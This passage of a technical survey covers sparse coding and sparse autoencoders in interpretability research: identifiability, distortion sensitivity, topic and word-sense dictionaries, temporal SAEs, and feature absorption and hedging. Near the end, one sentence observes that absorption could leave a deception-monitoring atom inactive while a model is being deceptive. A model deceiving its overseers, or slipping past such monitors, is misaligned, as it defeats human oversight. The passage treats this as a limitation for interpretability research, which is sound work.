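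A dictionary with one atom for every image, such as "cross in tile 17", does work. If none of the ten shapes is a weighted sum of the others, the images span 1,000 dimensions, so any dictionary that rebuilds them all exactly needs at least 1,000 atoms. By the standards of the classical theorems, this dictionary is a complete success, because each image uses one atom, the reconstruction is perfect, and Hillar and Sommer's theorem for k = 1 guarantees that no other dictionary of 1,000 atoms does the same. Yet no atom represents just "cross" or just "tile 17". Better training or more data would not help, because the method has already found the correct dictionary for its model, and the model is wrong for these images.

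When shapes share parts, fewer atoms are enough. If the ten shapes are different combinations of four strokes that don't overlap, the dictionary needs only 400 atoms, one for each stroke in each tile. These atoms are localised and oriented, much like those that Olshausen and Field found. They are even further from the true variables, because one shape in one place may now need several atoms.

The code still contains information about the object's class. With the 1,000-atom dictionary, the coefficients of the 100 cross atoms add up to a non-zero total exactly when the image contains a cross. But using this total requires knowing which 100 atoms represent crosses. The objective treats the dictionary as an unordered list, so a cross in tile 1 is no closer to a cross in tile 2 than to a square in tile 2. A classifier can learn the grouping from labelled examples, so its accuracy doesn't prove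 that any single coefficient represents the class.

Real objects vary in many more ways. In *In search of invariance in brains and machines*, Olshausen (2023) counts nine ways for a single object: three in position, three in rotation and three photometric. If each has 100 distinct states, one object can produce 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, different images. A dictionary cannot hold an atom for every image, but it can hold atoms for the edges that the images share.

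Some researchers have therefore given the model separate variables for what is in an image and how it appears, rather than only adding atoms. *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding* (2020) notes that ordinary sparse coding mixes shape and transformation, and combines a sparse code for shape with a second set of variables for continuous transformations such as shifts and rotations. Kymn, Mazelet and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Factorization of Visual Scenes with Convolutional Sparse Coding and Resonator Networks*, learn sparse features, encode them in a long vector, and use a separate network to split that vector into factors that describe the scene.

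### Stacking sparse codes

A sparse code doesn't explain how the edges in an image depend on one another. The usual penalty is a sum with one term per coefficient, which, as Olshausen and Field point out, amounts to assuming that the coefficients are independent. In photographs they are dependent, because an object's outline is usually longer than one atom. When one edge atom is active, the next one along the outline is likely to be active too.

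Overlapping atoms add a second kind of dependence because several respond to the same edge. *Differential response of the retinal neural code with respect to the sparseness* (2016) searches for the sparsest code to remove this duplication before measuring how edges occur together. The dependence from the outlines themselves remains and is a clue to a missing variable, the object that produced the edges. Olshausen and Field suggested that the remaining dependences might help explain cells at later stages of vision.

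The obvious next step is to learn a second dictionary from the codes of the first. *From biological vision to unsupervised hierarchical sparse coding* (2018) did this with photographs of faces. The first layer learned eight edge-like atoms of 8 by 8 pixels, and the second learned 16 larger, more specific patterns of 23 by 23 pixels. The paper describes the layers as estimating a hierarchy of hidden physical causes but leaves classification tests to future work.

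*Inference via sparse coding in a hierarchical vision model* (2022) tested sparse coding on classification, where it performed worse than independent component analysis, a closely related method that looks for statistically independent components. Sparse coding was better at filling in deleted regions of an image, and it came closer to the texture sensitivity measured in the second visual area of the cortex. Both advantages depended on making the code sparser.

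If each layer in a stack rebuilds the one below by adding atoms, the two layers together still only add, so every second-layer atom is a fixed picture made of first-layer atoms. In the tile example, a second layer could combine four strokes into "square in tile 17", but it would need an operation that ignores position to represent "square" in any tile.

### Small distortions and large changes in the code

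Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, measured how sparse codes respond when an image changes slightly. They trained 784 atoms on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. They compared three kinds of very small change: random noise, a step towards another randomly chosen image, and a slight warping that leaves the digit recognisable. For each, they divided the size of the change in the code by the size of the change in the pixels.

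A code that helped with recognition would respond less to warping than to a step towards another image, usually of a different digit. The sparse codes instead responded most to warping and least to noise at all five settings of λ that Luther and Seung tried. The hidden layer of a small network trained to classify digits responded less to warping than to a step towards another image, so the results for pixels may not hold for a trained network's activations.

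The cause is cancellation between active atoms. Suppose two active atoms, w₁ and w₂, have cosine similarity c, and the image changes by a small multiple of w₁ − w₂. One coefficient rises and the other falls by the same amount, but their effects on the image partly cancel. The change in the code is therefore 1/√(1 − c) times the change in the pixels, or about 1.6 times for c = 0.6. Warping often changes an image in this way, because the most similar atoms tend to be slightly shifted versions of each other, and subtracting one from the other moves a bit of ink without adding much.

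Larger groups of atoms can cancel much more completely than pairs. The first digit that Luther and Seung examined had 122 active atoms. No two had a similarity much above 0.6, but one weighted combination of them cancelled so well that a change in that direction was 6.33 times as large in the code as in the image. A single pair would need a similarity of 0.975 to do the same. The dictionary's restricted isometry constant δ must therefore be at least 0.975, far above the 0.41 that the classical guarantee allows.

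The sensitivity also affected classification. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar labelled one, reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on raw pixels but did worse on the sparse codes, regardless of the number of labelled examples. A linear classifier did better on the codes than on pixels when it had more than about ten labelled examples per digit, and slightly worse when it had fewer. But it never did better on the codes than on the output of a network with random weights.

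That comparison somewhat favours the random network, which had 7,840 outputs while the sparse code had only 784, but it still shows that a gain over pixels is no evidence of meaningful atoms. The sensitivity ratio alone cannot rule out that part of the code stayed stable under warping, because Luther and Seung measured the whole code. An ideal code with separate variables for identity and position would also change under warping, but only in the part that describes position. The nearest-neighbour result shows that any stable part was not large enough to determine which codes were close together.

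Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026) report further evidence for this in *Binary Sparse Codes*. On MNIST, they found that images with similar dictionary-learning codes shared a label less often than images with similar pixels. Their evidence is weaker because they used only 1,000 digits and reduced each code to its 16 largest coefficients, recorded only as active. They suspect this last step destroyed much of the structure.

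In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of SAE directly on MNIST pixels and looked most closely at those with 1,000 atoms. The ReLU version learned atoms that look like whole digits, while TopK and JumpReLU learned pen strokes. Luther and Seung saw the same shift within one method. As they raised λ from 0.03 to 3, their atoms went from spots and strokes to whole digits. The data alone therefore don't determine whether the atoms are strokes or whole digits, and even a whole-digit atom shows only one way to write that digit.

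Costa and colleagues also built an SAE that picks one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. It tended to choose a digit-like atom first and then refine it with strokes. The atoms in its dictionary overlapped more than those in the other SAEs' dictionaries, but the atoms it chose for any one image overlapped less. This lower overlap within an image might reduce cancellation, though Costa and colleagues did not test the response to warping.

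### Learned and random dictionaries

If learned atoms captured the true variables of images, replacing them with arbitrary ones should seriously harm recognition. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, tested this by pairing each kind of dictionary with each kind of encoder. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 1,600 atoms on patches of 6 by 6 pixels, averaged the codes over each quarter of the image and trained a linear classifier on the result.

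The table gives the percentage accuracy for different dictionaries, always with sparse coding as the encoder. NORB contains images of objects against cluttered backgrounds. For Caltech 101, which contains photographs of many kinds of object, the input was standard hand-designed image descriptors instead of pixels.

| Dictionary | CIFAR-10 | NORB | Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 74.0 | 93.8 | 67.2 |
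| Patches or descriptors picked at random from the data | 76.6 | 95.0 | 72.6 |
| Learned by sparse coding | 78.5 | 94.1 | 72.6 |
| Learned with one active atom per input | 78.7 | 94.2 | 71.9 |

Learning the dictionary instead of using random patches raised accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10, made no difference on Caltech 101, and lowered it by almost a point on NORB. The choice of encoder mattered more. With the dictionary in the last row, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 71.4 per cent when the encoder also used only one atom per patch and 78.7 per cent when it used sparse coding. With random patches as atoms, a simple threshold encoder, much like that of a ReLU SAE, reached 79.1 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 78.8 per cent for sparse coding as both dictionary learner and encoder.

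Coates and Ng conclude that the atoms only need to "roughly tile the space" of the data, so that every input has a few atoms near it. They expect learning to matter more when the dictionary is small. Random patches do contain real edges, because they are cut from real images, and they beat pure noise on all three collections. But there is no reason to expect 1,600 random patches to be the variables behind a photograph. If they support recognition about as well as learned atoms do, accuracy cannot show that the learned atoms are those variables.

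The two studies seem to disagree about whether sparse coding helps when labels are scarce, but they made different comparisons. Coates and Ng compared it with a threshold encoder and found it especially useful in that situation. On STL-10, a collection with few labelled images, sparse coding reached 59.0 per cent, against 54.9 for the threshold encoder. Luther and Seung compared sparse codes with raw pixels and found that the codes did worse. Coates and Ng's systems also pooled the codes over regions of the image before classifying. Pooling discards the exact position of an edge, and Luther and Seung mention it as a known way to make sparse codes less sensitive. This step, which Coates and Ng designed by hand, probably provided the tolerance of small movements that recognition requires.

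## Text: topics, word senses and context

Word counts avoid one of the main difficulties with pixels. Moving an object changes which pixels show it, but the count for "ballot" is the same wherever the word appears in a document. Topics also combine additively, at least roughly. A news story that is half about sport and half about politics has about half the usual number of words from each, so a sparse sum of topics can represent it.

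Word counts discard word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same counts, although the dog and the man have swapped grammatical roles. Counts also lose most of the evidence about who is speaking and whether a sentence makes a claim or answers one. They preserve some evidence about word sense. The count of "bat" doesn't show whether the bat is an animal or a club, but the other words in the document might. A language model processes words in order, so its activations could contain directions for all of these variables. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) divides such variables into high-level ones, such as subject matter and the speaker's intent, which change slowly, and low-level ones, such as a word's grammatical gender, which can change at every word.

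### Topics and anchor words

Even topics can be ambiguous. Suppose three documents contain these words:

| Document | "striker" | "ballot" | "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Each topic is an atom that lists how often the three words occur in one unit of that topic. At least two pairs of topics reproduce the table exactly:

| Topics, as ("striker", "ballot", "win") | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
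|---|---|---|---|
| Sport (4, 0, 2) and politics (0, 4, 2) | 3 and 1 units | 1 and 3 units | 2 and 2 units |
| Mostly sport (3, 1, 2) and mostly politics (1, 3, 2) | 4 and 0 units | 0 and 4 units | 2 and 2 units |

If sport and politics are the true topics, a sparsity penalty favours the mixed topics over them. The mixed topics need only four non-zero coefficients for the three documents, while the true ones need six. With atoms of length 1, the L1 norm is also lower for the mixed topics, at 15.0 per document compared with 17.9 for the true ones. Every document covers both subjects, so the true codes are dense, although the links between topics and words are sparse.

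An anchor word occurs in only one topic, as "striker" does here. Requiring every topic to have an anchor word rules out the mixed pair, because all three words occur in both of its topics. The only pair left is sport and politics, up to order and scale. The anchors can also be found from the table, because the "win" column is half the sum of the other two, while building the "striker" column from the others requires subtraction.

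Donoho and Stodden used this idea in 2003 for tables of non-negative numbers, and Arora and colleagues did so in 2013 for topic models. In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) extend it to models in which a neural network turns the topics into word counts, so the topics' effects no longer have to add. They prove that the topics are identifiable, up to order and a one-to-one change of scale, if each has at least two anchor words that respond to it in the same way. Nobody needs to know the anchors in advance, and the topics may be correlated. The proof also requires other conditions, one of which fails if every article about sport also discusses politics and vice versa, because an anchor for sport is then as closely correlated with an anchor for politics as with another anchor for sport.

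Moran and colleagues' method puts the sparsity penalty on the link between topics and words. In simulations with two variables that were always active, it recovered them well up to a correlation of about 0.4 and less well beyond that. Another method, which made the codes sparse, did worse than an ordinary autoencoder of the same family with no sparsity. Moran and colleagues suggest this was probably because the true codes were not sparse.

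One topic learned from about 10,000 computer science abstracts had "task", "policy", "planning", "heuristic" and "decision" as its top words. Another had "given", "network", "method", "bayesian" and "neural". The first is easy to recognise as planning and reinforcement learning, but "given" and "method" could come from almost any abstract. There is no list of the abstracts' true topics to compare these with, so the result is evidence that learned topics can be readable, but not that they match the true ones.

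### Word senses as sums

Sparse coding has had more success with word senses. A word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to occur near a given word. Each word has one vector, so the vector for "tie" covers an article of clothing, a drawn match and the act of tying. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) argues that a word's vector is approximately an average of the vectors its separate senses would have, weighted by each sense's share of the word's uses. If three quarters of the uses of "tie" meant clothing and the rest meant a drawn match, the vector would be about 0.75 times the clothing vector plus 0.25 times the match vector.

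They derived this from a simplified model of how text is produced, then tested it by inventing ambiguous words. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both members of each pair with a single new word throughout Wikipedia, and learned vectors for the new words. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned vectors averaged about 0.9. It was still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which merged about 90 per cent of the vocabulary.

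The vector for "tie" can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore decomposed all the words together, so that "tie", "shoe" and "jacket" would have to share one clothing atom. They used 300-dimensional word vectors, about 2,000 atoms and at most five atoms per word. They chose 2,000 because dictionaries from different random starts then overlapped heavily, and merging them gave a dictionary of about the same size. They discarded around 100 atoms that seemed meaningless.

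The table shows words near each of the five atoms for "tie" and "spring":

| Word | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 | Atom 4 | Atom 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse | season, teams | scoreline, goalless | wires, cables | operatic, soprano |
| spring | beginning, months | dampers, brakes | flower, fragrant | creek, brook | humid, winters |

Most of these are sensible, but "tie" has two atoms for sport and one for opera singers. According to Arora and colleagues, the last atom or two are often mistakes. One reason is that every word gets up to five atoms, however many senses it has.

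A comparison with human judgement used 200 ambiguous words with 704 dictionary senses between them, each sense described by eight related words. In each trial, the algorithm received one ambiguous word and 20 senses, some belonging to other words, and had to pick the word's true senses. When it picked four, 65 per cent of its choices were correct, and it found 75 per cent of the true senses. Random choices would be correct about 18 per cent of the time. Graduate students took the same test, and the algorithm did about as well as the non-native English speakers among them.

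The score comes partly from comparing each candidate sense with the original word vector, because English has far more than 2,000 word senses and the atoms alone are too coarse. The code for "tie" lists the senses the word can have, so Arora and colleagues had to use the surrounding words to work out which one it has in a particular sentence.

### One atom for a word in one kind of text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each occurrence of a token has its own activation, which can reflect both the token and its context. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on such activations and found the atoms they expected, some for tokens and others for contexts. They also found many atoms they had not expected, each for a particular token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical writing. One of their larger dictionaries had more than a hundred atoms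 that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

If "the" and "mathematics" are two separate variables, the method has returned their combination. The L1 penalty favours this for the same reason it favoured the diagonal atom in the earlier example, which is that using one combined atom incurs a smaller penalty than using two separate ones. But a hundred tokens and a hundred contexts require 200 separate atoms or 10,000 combined ones, so only a large dictionary has room for the combinations. Consistent with this, Bricken and colleagues found that atoms in small dictionaries often represented a token or a context alone, and that the combinations appeared as the dictionaries grew.

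They mention the L1 penalty as a possible cause but suspect that the network itself uses combinations to some extent. In their one-layer model, each variable adds a fixed amount to the score of every possible next token, and adding scores multiplies odds. Suppose "the" makes "quotient" ten times as likely to come next, and a mathematical context makes it 20 times as likely. Together they make it about 200 times as likely, as long as it remains rare. If the right figure is 1,000, the network needs an extra addition to the score only when both are present, which a combined variable can supply.

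The atoms' effects on predictions are consistent with this. A general atom for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning raises "dataset" and "classifier". But an atom that merely added a "the" direction to a machine learning direction would probably have similar effects. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether the combined atom does anything that the separate directions together do not.

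Many atoms are simpler still and respond to a single token in any context. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of 3.5 million atoms from five models, finds that such atoms are concentrated in the first layer, where the network has processed little context. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) report in *Tokenized SAEs* that many atoms in one widely used set of SAEs mostly reflect simple statistics of the input. They suspect that very common patterns dominate the training data. To address this, they give the SAE a fixed vector for each token, so that it no longer needs atoms to represent which token is present.

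### Dependence between successive tokens

An ordinary SAE treats each token's activation as a separate data point, so shuffling the tokens in the training data would leave its objective unchanged. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as an assumption about probabilities. Because the objective adds the sparsity penalties for different tokens, it treats the codes at different positions as independent, with the same typical number of active atoms throughout a text.

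They measured activations in two language models and found that neither part of the assumption holds. The intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the activations vary, rose steadily with position in the text but stayed nearly constant in artificial data designed to have the same statistics at every position. The activations also depended heavily on earlier ones. Weighted sums of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance at the current token. Some of this is expected by chance, because 500 random directions would capture about 22 per cent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. The weights were also fitted to the same activation they were meant to explain. A module trained to rebuild activations from earlier ones alone explained 29 to 40 per cent of the variance,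 which is still a large share given that the objective assumes independence.

Fixing the number of active atoms becomes a problem when the intrinsic dimension of the activations rises. Suppose activations vary in two directions but only one atom may be active. Each atom covers a line, so two neighbouring points on the plane will usually need different atoms. Lubana and colleagues prove more generally that if activations vary in more directions than there are active atoms, an accurate SAE must switch atoms even between nearby points. A gradual change in meaning can then look like a series of unrelated events.

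Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a predictable part, built from earlier tokens, and a novel part, which it encodes sparsely like an ordinary SAE. To see what each code captured, they divided the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves. The table gives each code's similarity to each half, from 0 to 1.

| Code | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
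| Ordinary SAEs (three kinds) | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

This difference did not show up in reconstruction, as the new method and the best ordinary SAE both explained 79 per cent of the variance on ordinary web text.

In 50 synthetic stories with clear breaks between events, the predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events, whereas SAE codes generally had low similarity in both cases. In 1,000 conversations, only the predictable codes cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's. The predictable codes also gave more consistent results on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb.

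These comparisons somewhat favour the new method, because its predictable part is a weighted average over earlier tokens and so must change more smoothly than a code computed separately for each token. A stronger test is to change the code and check the model's output. Lubana and colleagues did this with word sequences generated by a random walk on a network of nine words, whose structure the model could learn only from its context. Replacing one word's predictable code with another's changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words, while this never worked with the other codes. The predictable part is also not sparse. It shows that the activations contain the slow information, but it doesn't provide separate atoms for the speaker and the current event.

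### Training on longer stretches of text

Bhalla and colleagues keep the sparse code but change the training objective. They train 20 per cent of the atoms to have similar codes on adjacent tokens and different codes on tokens from other texts. On exam questions, simple classifiers using the resulting codes identified a question's subject considerably better than classifiers using ordinary SAE codes, and identified parts of speech almost as well. The new objective made reconstruction only slightly worse.

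When Bhalla and colleagues changed the training to match each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy at identifying which question a token came from rose by 0.11, but accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. The activations came from the same model in both cases, so the choice of objective partly determines which variables are easy to read from the code.

Smoothness may not suit every high-level variable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that atoms for concepts often activate at scattered positions in a text. Its method therefore trains on the average activation over a whole span, such as one conversation turn, without constraining how activation varies within the span.

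In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare SAEs trained on single tokens with two kinds trained on spans of 32 to 512 tokens. One kind reconstructs a span's average activation. The other predicts the average activation of a neighbouring span, which should favour information the two spans share, such as their subject, over exact wording. They trained both kinds with 65,536 atoms on a 9-billion-parameter model.

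In a random sample of 1,000 atoms, 34.8 per cent of those from the SAE that reconstructed its own span represented a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain, compared with 17.2 per cent for an ordinary SAE. The same span-level SAE found 66 per cent of the passages in which a model switched from one line of reasoning to another, even after Wang and colleagues had removed giveaway words such as "wait". The single-token SAEs found less than 5 per cent. The SAE that predicted a neighbouring span was best at matching passages that came from the same document but shared few words. It placed the right passage among its top five choices 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for Bhalla and colleagues' method.

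Averaging therefore helps with topics and stages of an argument, though almost two thirds of the sampled atoms still failed the test for a stable concept. It also loses detail, since one code for a whole span doesn't indicate which word is the subject of a verb. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids choosing a single span length by learning a separate timescale for each atom, so some can persist over many tokens while others change at every token. However, the method doesn't explicitly model how atoms depend on one another.

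## Variables that occur together or contain one another

Variables can also depend on one another within a single input. "Labrador" never occurs without "dog", and "snow" occurs mostly with "winter". When variables are dependent in this way, a wrong dictionary can have a lower objective than the true one, in which case neither more data nor better training will help.

### A "dog" atom with a gap for labradors

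Suppose a network represents "dog" with a direction v₁ of length 1, and "labrador" adds a direction v₂, also of length 1 and at right angles to v₁. A poodle's activation is then v₁, and a labrador's is v₁ + v₂. The true dictionary has the atoms v₁ and v₂. A rival dictionary keeps v₁ but replaces v₂ with a combined atom, 0.71v₁ + 0.71v₂, which also has length 1. Both dictionaries rebuild every dog exactly:

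| Input | Code with the true atoms | L1 | Code with v₁ and the combined atom | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any other dog | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Labrador | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The combined atom lowers the L1 of every labrador by 0.59 and leaves that of other dogs unchanged. If 30 per cent of the dogs are labradors, the average L1 falls from 1.30 to 1.12, so perfect training would return the wrong dictionary. This holds whatever the lengths of v₁ and v₂. When atoms have length 1 and coefficients are positive, L1 is the length of the path from zero to the data point formed by placing the scaled atoms end to end. The combined atom makes that path straight, which is shorter than a path that turns a corner.

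In the sparser code, atom v₁ is active for every dog except labradors. This is absorption, in which the specific atom takes over part of the general variable and the general atom is inactive whenever the specific one is active. Someone who looked at the inputs that activate v₁ most strongly would see many breeds and label the atom "dog".

The point (1, 1) in the first section was ambiguous because the dictionary had a spare atom. Here there are two variables and two atoms, and the problem arises because every labrador is a dog, so v₂ never occurs without v₁. If v₂ stood for "outdoors" instead, some inputs would contain v₂ alone. The combined atom could rebuild those only with a coefficient of −1 on "dog", which the usual encoders cannot produce. But they can easily leave the "dog" atom inactive for labradors, because the encoder for v₁ only has to subtract the amount of v₂ from the amount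 of v₁, which gives 1 for a poodle and 0 for a labrador.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the effect and proved that it lowers the objective. The proof varies δ from 0 (the true solution) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, while the penalty falls steadily. The proof lets the specific atom grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the reduction. With that length fixed at 1, the L1 of a labrador is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

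A TopK encoder has no sparsity penalty, but it limits how many atoms can be active. If the limit is one, the true atoms leave a squared error of 1 on each labrador, while the combined atom leaves none. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a toy model with this type of encoder.

Splitting occurs when the dictionary has room for a combined atom for every breed, so the general atom has no inputs left and disappears. It reduces the penalty per input by the same amount as absorption but needs an atom for each breed, so it appears as dictionaries grow and may continue indefinitely in very wide ones. Bricken and colleagues found an atom for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that larger dictionaries replaced with separate atoms for digits, letters and other cases. Splitting does less harm than absorption because each narrow atom is active on the inputs its label describes, but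 the dictionary no longer has an atom for what the narrow ones have in common.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* finds that a dictionary can have correct codes but incorrect directions. The reverse can also happen, and the labrador example contains both failures. The combined atom is active for exactly the right inputs, but it points 45 degrees away from v₂. Atom v₁ has exactly the right direction for "dog" but is inactive for some dogs.

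In the same analysis, splitting comes from the objective itself, while absorption comes from the order in which atoms form, because each atom changes what is left for the others to reconstruct. Tang and colleagues show that nested concepts can create points where training gets stuck in an absorption pattern. Better training would not remove absorption under an L1 penalty, because the absorbed dictionary has a lower objective value than the one without absorption. It would be enough only if these points were the sole cause. Tang and colleagues' idealised loss contains only reconstruction error, which is the same for both dictionaries.

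### First letters and the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using a word's first letter, a general variable whose true value is easy to check. "Starts with S" contains "short" just as "dog" contains "labrador". They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, which is good at naming first letters after a few examples. They tested SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large public collection of SAEs for this model. They also trained their own SAEs on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

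"A Is for Absorption" tested how well SAE atoms identify the first letter of a word. For each letter, it trained a probe on the activations and found the atom whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with few active atoms per input, the letter atoms seldom responded to words that began with other letters, but they missed many words that began with their own. In SAEs with many active atoms, the letter atoms missed few of the right words but often responded to wrong ones.

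One SAE at layer 3 had an atom that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which counts both missed words and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet this atom did not activate on "short", even though the S probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. An atom that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants activated instead. Its cosine similarity to the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's, but it activated about five times as strongly. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main atom normally does.

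Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used this component. Setting the "short" atom to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other atom to zero. When they first removed only the S direction from the atom, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore using "starts with S" on the word "short", even though the atom with that label did not activate.

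To measure how common this was, they looked for words whose first letter the probe identified but which activated none of the atoms for that letter. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other atom had a clearly larger effect on the model's answer than the rest and also pointed slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and it was more common in SAEs with more atoms or fewer active at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) later applied the same approach to an SAE with 65,536 atoms and an average of 40 active, and found a rate of 0.49.

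The measure probably misses some cases, because it doesn't count words on which the letter atom is weakly active or words on which several atoms share the absorbed variable. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activation at the word has little effect.

First letters may be unusually prone to absorption. A word always has the same first letter, so the nesting is perfect, and SAEs have many atoms for single words. Absorption should be weaker when the nesting is looser. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy models, the specific variable occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time. The general atom's coefficient fell only partly, from 1.00 when its variable was present alone to 0.67 when both were present.

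Absorption also makes atoms less reliable for controlling a model. When Chanin and colleagues turned off the atom for a word's first letter and turned on another letter's atom, the model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Anyone who used an atom to monitor a model for deception would have a similar problem, because the atom could be inactive even when the model was being deceptive.

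### When one atom has to serve for two variables

Since absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, a smaller dictionary might seem safer. Suppose there is room for only one atom, its coefficient is 1 for every dog, and 30 per cent of dogs are labradors. If the atom is v₁, the squared error is 1 for each labrador and 0 for other dogs, an average of 0.30. If the atom is v₁ + av₂, the average error is

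0.7a² + 0.3(1 − a)²

This is smallest at a = 0.3, where it equals 0.21. The best atom is therefore v₁ + 0.3v₂, the average of all the dogs, which matches neither variable. Allowing a different coefficient for each dog doesn't help, because the best direction is then v₁ + 0.37v₂.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging. Absorption and splitting reduce the sparsity cost, whereas hedging reduces reconstruction error. It also doesn't require nesting, because any correlation between a variable that has an atom and one that doesn't can be enough. They demonstrated this with SAEs that had a single atom and data with two variables, the first of which was active on a quarter of inputs:

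| How often the second variable was active | What the atom learned | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, independently of the first | The first variable | None needed |
| 20% with the first, never without it | The first plus some of the second | Did not help |
| 20% with the first, 10% without it | The first plus some of the second | Removed the mixing |
| 10% with the first, 20% without it | The first minus some of the second | Did not help |

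The stronger penalty helped only in the third case. There, an atom that mixes in the second variable is also active on inputs that contain the second variable alone, which increases the penalty. When the variables were merely correlated, an SAE with two atoms recovered both correctly.

Even when the variables were independent, the SAE's constant offset picked up the second variable at a strength of 0.2, equal to that variable's frequency. The offset works like an atom that is always active, so every variable is nested inside it. Hedging therefore gives the offset a component of any variable that has no atom.

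The true directions in a language model are unknown, so hedging is harder to detect. Chanin and colleagues added 64 atoms to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the extra atoms. If the old atoms had contained parts of the variables that the new atoms came to represent, the old atoms should have changed along the new atoms' directions. The researchers measured this change relative to the copy and subtracted the change along 64 random directions.

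On Gemma 2 2B, they tried SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 atoms. The change was above zero at every size, but much larger in SAEs with 4,096 atoms or fewer. The measure ignores whether an old atom moved towards the new ones or away from them, so it doesn't prove that the old atoms lost anything. In one case they examined in detail, the change was a loss, as expected. They added a single atom, which came to represent stylesheet files in web pages. The old atom that lost most of this direction was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to stylesheets.

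Changing the dictionary size therefore doesn't eliminate both hedging and absorption. Even very wide SAEs seem to miss some variables, so hedging can still occur, and the variables they do represent are more prone to absorption.

### What an optimal dictionary cannot contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, generalizes these observations by deriving conditions that any local minimum of the L1 objective must satisfy when coefficients are non-negative, without assuming a particular encoder. One consequence is that an optimal atom can't be active only when another atom is.

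In the labrador example, the L1 penalty on a labrador starts to fall as soon as the labrador atom tilts towards "dog". The true dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and training that started there would move away from it.

The general condition is easiest to picture on a chart with one dot for each input. The horizontal axis gives the strength of the "dog" atom, and the vertical axis gives the strength of another atom divided by its average over all inputs. The dots on the left-hand edge, where "dog" has zero strength, must extend from zero up to a height of at least 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two atoms. For atoms at right angles, that height is 1.

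If the other atom is "outdoors", the dots pass this height easily. An atom that is active at a constant strength on 2 per cent of inputs reaches 50 times its average whenever it is active. If the other atom is "labrador", every dot on the edge is at zero because every labrador is a dog, so the pair fails unless the two atoms are identical.

With more than two atoms, each dot has a coordinate for every other atom. The convex hull of the dots is the region that a tight skin stretched around them would enclose. The angles between the atoms determine a point that must lie inside this hull.

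Atoms for mutually exclusive categories pass this test if they are at right angles and some inputs belong to none of the categories. Splitting produces such categories when it replaces "dog" with separate breeds, and absorption produces them when it replaces "dog" and "labrador" with "labrador" and "dog but not labrador". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one category holds the remaining cases. A related condition implies hedging when the dictionary leaves out a variable. If an optimal dictionary has an atom for "dog" and none for "labrador", the dog atom must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are at right angles.

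Under these conditions, an optimal dictionary contains no nested atoms whether or not the network represents nested variables, so a missing hierarchy among the atoms is not evidence that the network lacks one. In the first-letter case, the network used the S direction on "short" even though the SAE's S atom did not activate, which is direct evidence that the network has the general variable.

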